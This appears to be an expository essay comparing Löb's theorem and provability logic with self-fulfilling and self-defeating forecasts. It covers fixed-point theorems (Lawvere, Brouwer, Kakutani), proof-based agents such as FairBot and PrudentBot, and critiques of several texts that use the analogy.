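Now suppose the program reads a published forecast instead, and rings the bell if and only if the forecast is above 90%. The reaction function f(p) is 1 for p above 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Only forecasts of 0% and 100% are correct. Both have an expected penalty of zero under the quadratic score, so a forecaster who cares only about her score has no reason to prefer one over the other.

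The forecaster can publish any figure, and the program responds to it, whereas PA's axioms and rules already determine what PA proves. Löb's theorem shows that they lead to a proof of x, so a forecast of 0% does not correspond to PA having no proof that the bell will ring.

The contrast is sharper when two opposite beliefs would each make themselves true. For Merton's bank, a forecast of either 2% or 95% would be correct if published. Let x now be "the bank fails", and suppose a formal system proved both "if x is provable, then x" and "if not-x is provable, then not-x". By Löb's theorem, it would prove both x and not-x, so it would be inconsistent. The bank case involves no contradiction because the agency publishes only one forecast.

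One could try to imitate the bank with a program that searches for proofs that it will close or stay open, and acts on the first one it finds. This replaces "x is provable" with "x has a proof that comes before any proof of not-x", a notion due to the logician J. Barkley Rosser. Löb's theorem fails for this notion. PA proves 0 = 0 and can check that no refutation comes earlier, so 0 = 0 is equivalent to the claim that 0 = 0 has a proof before any refutation. PA also refutes 0 = 1 and can check that no proof comes earlier, so 0 = 1 is equivalent to the claim that 0 = 1 has a proof before any refutation. So Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability no longer has a single answer, since 0 = 0 is true and 0 = 1 is false. Comparing proofs with refutations therefore resembles forecasting more closely than ordinary provability does.

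### Why provability logic has only one answer

Provability logic, also called GL after Gödel and Löb, is the study of what follows about □ from the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved its main result in the mid-1970s. If a definition of a sentence p mentions p only inside a □, then some sentence that doesn't refer to itself fits the definition, and any other sentence that fits is provably equivalent to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* concludes that self-reference is in this sense not really necessary.

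If p occurs inside only one □, we can find the sentence in two steps. The first is to replace the whole boxed part of the definition with a true statement and simplify. The second is to substitute the result for p in the original definition.

| Definition of p | Result of the first step | Equivalent sentence without self-reference |
|---|---|---|
| p is provable | True | A true statement such as 0 = 0 |
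| p is not provable | False | 0 = 1 is not provable (the system is consistent) |
| If p is provable, then x | x | If x is provable, then x |
| "If p, then x" is provable | True | x is provable |

Löb's proof uses the third definition for ψ. Checking the last row requires showing that "x is provable" is equivalent to "it is provable that if x is provable, then x", which is Löb's theorem stated inside the system.

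The proof that there is only one answer also uses Löb's theorem. Suppose B and C both fit the same definition, and let E be the sentence "B and C are equivalent".

1. If E is provable, the system can replace B with C inside any □. The definition mentions p only inside a □, so it gives equivalent results for B and C.
2. B is equivalent to the result for B, and C to the result for C. So B and C are equivalent, which is what E states.
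3. The system has therefore proved □E → E. By Löb's theorem, it proves E.

A similar argument would not work for the bank. If the forecasts of 2% and 95% were the same, they would have the same effect, but no theorem lets us infer from this that they are the same.

Conversely, *Lewisian Fixed Points I* (2019) notes that Löb's principle follows if every definition of this kind has a sentence that fits it. *Constructive Modalities with Provability Smack* (2017) shows that a principle guaranteeing uniqueness can replace Löb's as an axiom, even in a weaker, constructive logic. So if a reading of □ allows a bank to have two self-confirming forecasts, either Löb's theorem or one of the conditions behind it must fail. Threshold belief violates the condition that lets an agent combine two beliefs.

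Possible worlds give a more visual explanation. Each world may link to others, and □x is true in a world if x is true in every world it links to. GL is the logic of arrangements in which each world links directly to every world it can reach through others, and no chain of links goes on forever. Let p be "p is not provable". In a dead end, a world with no links, □p is true because there are no linked worlds to check, so p is false. Every other world links to at least one dead end, so □p is false in that world and p is true. Working backwards from the dead ends therefore gives p exactly one possible value in each world.

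The regress in provability logic therefore has a bottom level, unlike the newspaper's forecast, which depends on how depositors react to that same forecast. The closest counterpart for the newspaper is an influence strength L below 1, where the starting guess stops mattering. *First steps in synthetic guarded domain theory* (2012) makes this connection exact for definitions that mention the thing being defined only under an operator meaning roughly "one step later". Such definitions behave like a reaction function with L below 1, and a version of Banach's theorem gives each of them exactly one fixed point.

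### An event that fails if someone believes it

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to "G is not provable in PA". If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so G is true. If PA is also sound, it doesn't prove the negation of G either. The self-defeating sentence therefore has a definite truth value, and PA avoids error by leaving it undecided.

A forecaster who has to publish a number can't do the same. With the contrarian drivers, every figure the forecaster could publish is wrong, but if their reaction were continuous, some figure would be correct. For sentences about an agent's own probability, solutions that allow slight imprecision or randomisation put that probability at the threshold, as when a logical inductor's price approaches 50 cents.

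In both cases, though, an outsider can get the right answer. The stronger system PA+1 proves G, and Takács's predictor could write the right colour in a notebook that the circuit can't detect. Neither removes the problem for good, because PA+1 has an unprovable sentence of its own, and the notebook entry would fail if the circuit could read it.

### Scores and strength of proof

Löb's theorem has no counterpart to the merger analyst's misreport. The analyst scores better by reporting 90% than by reporting the correct 80%, whereas a sound formal system proves only true sentences and isn't rewarded for proving a false one.

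Programs that act on proofs can have goals, and their designers choose which proofs they search for. That choice makes FairBots cooperate with each other and CUPODs defect against each other, but the proof's conclusion is true in both cases. When such a program chooses badly, as the one that takes $5 instead of $10 does, it misapplies a true statement about an option it rejects. An optimising predictor can fail by publishing a figure that is inaccurate by its own calculations.

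Löbian results also depend on exactly what each participant can prove. Abram Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* observes that a small difference in proof strength can determine whether agents cooperate, although it should hardly matter to someone who is confident that both systems are sound. For example, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot only because it looks for one of its two proofs in PA+1, which adds to PA a single axiom that nearly all mathematicians accept. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it would defect, and FairBot would then find no proof of cooperation and defect too.

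Forecasts are usually less fragile. Suppose the analyst forecasting the bill overestimates its chance by one percentage point, whatever forecast she publishes. She solves p = 0.31 + 0.4p and publishes 51.7% instead of 50%. The real chance becomes 50.7%, so she is wrong by only one point. But a small error can change the outcome completely when people react at a sharp threshold. The bell rings when the forecast is above 90%, so raising the forecast from 90% to 91% makes it ring.

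### Diagonal and topological fixed points

Löb's proof and the proofs that a correct forecast exists use different mathematics. In 1969 William Lawvere published a theorem that describes the pattern behind Gödel's sentence, the halting problem and programs that print their own code. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, restates it without the language of category theory.

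Imagine a table with a row and a column for each program. The entry E(a, x) is the result when program a reads the text of program x. Let g be any rule that turns one result into another, and let h(x) = g(E(x, x)). To compute h(x), one runs x on its own text and applies g. If some program a computes h, its entry for its own text is

E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).

This entry is a fixed point of g. Lawvere's theorem states that if the table has a row for every function of the permitted kind, every permitted g has a fixed point.

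If some g has no fixed point, the table must be incomplete. Suppose the results are 0 and 1, g swaps them, and the rows of a small table are 011, 110 and 000. The diagonal (the first entry of the first row, the second of the second and the third of the third) is 010. Swapping its entries gives 101, which is not one of the rows. The same happens with a longer table, because the swapped diagonal differs from every row in at least one place.

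Higuchi (2025) proves in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that a table can have a row for every function between ordinary sets only when there is a single possible result. With more than one possible result, the theorem can guarantee fixed points only if it restricts which functions need a row.

Another difference is that a self-confirming forecast must equal the resulting probability as a number, while a diagonal fixed point may match its definition in a looser sense. Suppose g adds one to a program's number in a list of all programs. No number equals itself plus one, but by Kleene's recursion theorem some program behaves exactly like the next one in the list. Similarly, Löb's ψ is provably equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then x" without being the same string of symbols.

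Brouwer's theorem requires continuity instead of a table of programs. It guarantees that a fixed point exists but doesn't identify it, whereas Lawvere's proof constructs one from the row for h. Grunberg and Modigliani needed only Brouwer's theorem for their market. The 2013 logic of Christiano and colleagues uses both approaches. A diagonal construction produces the probabilistic liar, and Kakutani's theorem, an extension of Brouwer's, guarantees that a consistent probability exists for it.

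Lawvere's theorem would also prove that every continuous reaction function has a fixed point if there were a suitable space of programs. The programs would have to vary continuously and include one for every continuous function from programs to numbers between 0 and 1. The question of whether such a space exists came from MIRI's work on decision theory. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere*, concludes that it does not, so Brouwer's theorem does not follow directly from Lawvere's even for a single probability. He instead derives Brouwer's theorem from a modified version of Lawvere's that uses two different notions of closeness on the same set. *The Countable Reals* (2024) describes an unusual mathematical universe where the direct derivation does work. There, a list numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on can include every infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and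 1, which Cantor's diagonal argument rules out in ordinary mathematics.

*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) extends the diagonal argument to agents with beliefs about each other. In the Brandenburger-Keisler paradox, Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Answering either yes or no to "Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?" leads to a contradiction. So, as with the missing row, a model of the two agents can't include every belief that its language can describe.

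### Three texts that use the analogy

The online post *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that for an agent that models itself well enough, predicting an action amounts to deciding on it. It argues, using Löb's theorem, that an agent that accepts "if I believe x, then x" must eventually believe x. It adds that there are many such claims, perhaps contradictory, and advises the agent to choose the most effective one.

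These two steps use different meanings of "believe". If it means "prove", Löb's theorem applies and the agent has no choice. Accepting the claim for both x and not-x would then make the agent inconsistent. The post tries to allow for choice by assuming that the agent is a logical inductor, which takes time to learn what it can prove. But if x is a theorem, doubting it in the meantime is only a temporary mistake.

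The post's example is self-confidence, where belief comes in degrees. Suppose a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam studies hard and has a 90% chance of passing, while one who is 10% confident gives up and has a 10% chance. Both beliefs are accurate, and Löb's theorem doesn't favour either. The advice to choose the more productive belief is sensible here, but it comes from comparing fixed points, not from Löb's theorem.

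The post also describes weakness of will as a failure to predict oneself. A commenter objected that someone can know exactly what he will do and still wish he would do something else.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* is more careful. It treats Löb's theorem as an obstacle to trust, as with the program at the power station, but also as a tool. Designers can make a desirable x follow from belief in x, as FairBot's code does for cooperation. Demski then says that neither use carries over well to uncertain beliefs, but the analogy with forecasting would have to hold for such beliefs.

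A commenter on the article adds a point about values that the formal theorem leaves out. If a prediction market gives x a high probability and people respond by bringing x about, they are in effect endorsing x. When x is terrible, they are going along with "self-fulfilling doom". They could instead adopt a policy of making x false whenever they believe it, but the commenter points out that this prevents the belief and not necessarily x. The contrarian drivers, for example, make every confident forecast of a jam fail, but the road still jams when the forecast probability is low.

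*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025), a paper on how much organisations should disclose, is the least reliable of the three. It uses Lawvere's theorem to argue that disclosure and the public's response to it must have an equilibrium. Lawvere's theorem assumes a table that covers every permitted function, but the paper's version requires only that one function be picked out, which is nearly always possible. The conclusion is false for drivers who avoid a road when a service announces "jam" and fill it when the service announces "clear". The proof also assumes at one point that the fixed point it needs exists. The paper later uses Kakutani's theorem for the same purpose, which is suitable but requires conditions on continuity and convexity. The need for such conditions shows that the earlier claim was too strong.

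Alpay and Alakkad also warn that someone could exploit a policy that endorses claims by giving it a risky claim that comes true if endorsed. They state Löb's theorem correctly, but their proof infers "the policy endorses the claim" from "if the policy endorses the claim, it endorses the claim", and the same inference would prove any sentence.

The warning makes sense for a program that endorses whatever it can prove, but it doesn't follow for a rating agency that endorses claims it considers at least 95% likely. "This bank is sound" and "this bank will fail" might each come true if the agency announced it, and the agency could announce either or neither. Alpay and Alakkad recommend asking for independent evidence. The agency could use this to learn how depositors would react to each announcement, but it would still have to choose between them.

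Point by point, the comparison comes out as follows.

| Point of comparison | Provability | Forecasts with influence |
|---|---|---|
| What ends the regress | A self-referential sentence | A forecast with f(p) = p |
| Event that happens exactly if believed | Provable, so it happens | 0% and 100% are both correct |
| Opposite beliefs that would each come true | Inconsistency | Two correct forecasts |
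| Event that happens exactly if not believed | True but unprovable | No correct forecast, or one at the threshold if the theory allows imprecision or randomisation |
| Number of fixed points | One, up to provable equivalence | One if L is below 1; otherwise there may be none or several |
| Effect of a reward for accuracy | None | Can favour an incorrect forecast |
| Effect of a small change in the reasoner | One axiom can reverse the result | Small if L is well below 1 |
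| Main type of fixed point | Diagonal (Lawvere) | Topological (Brouwer) |
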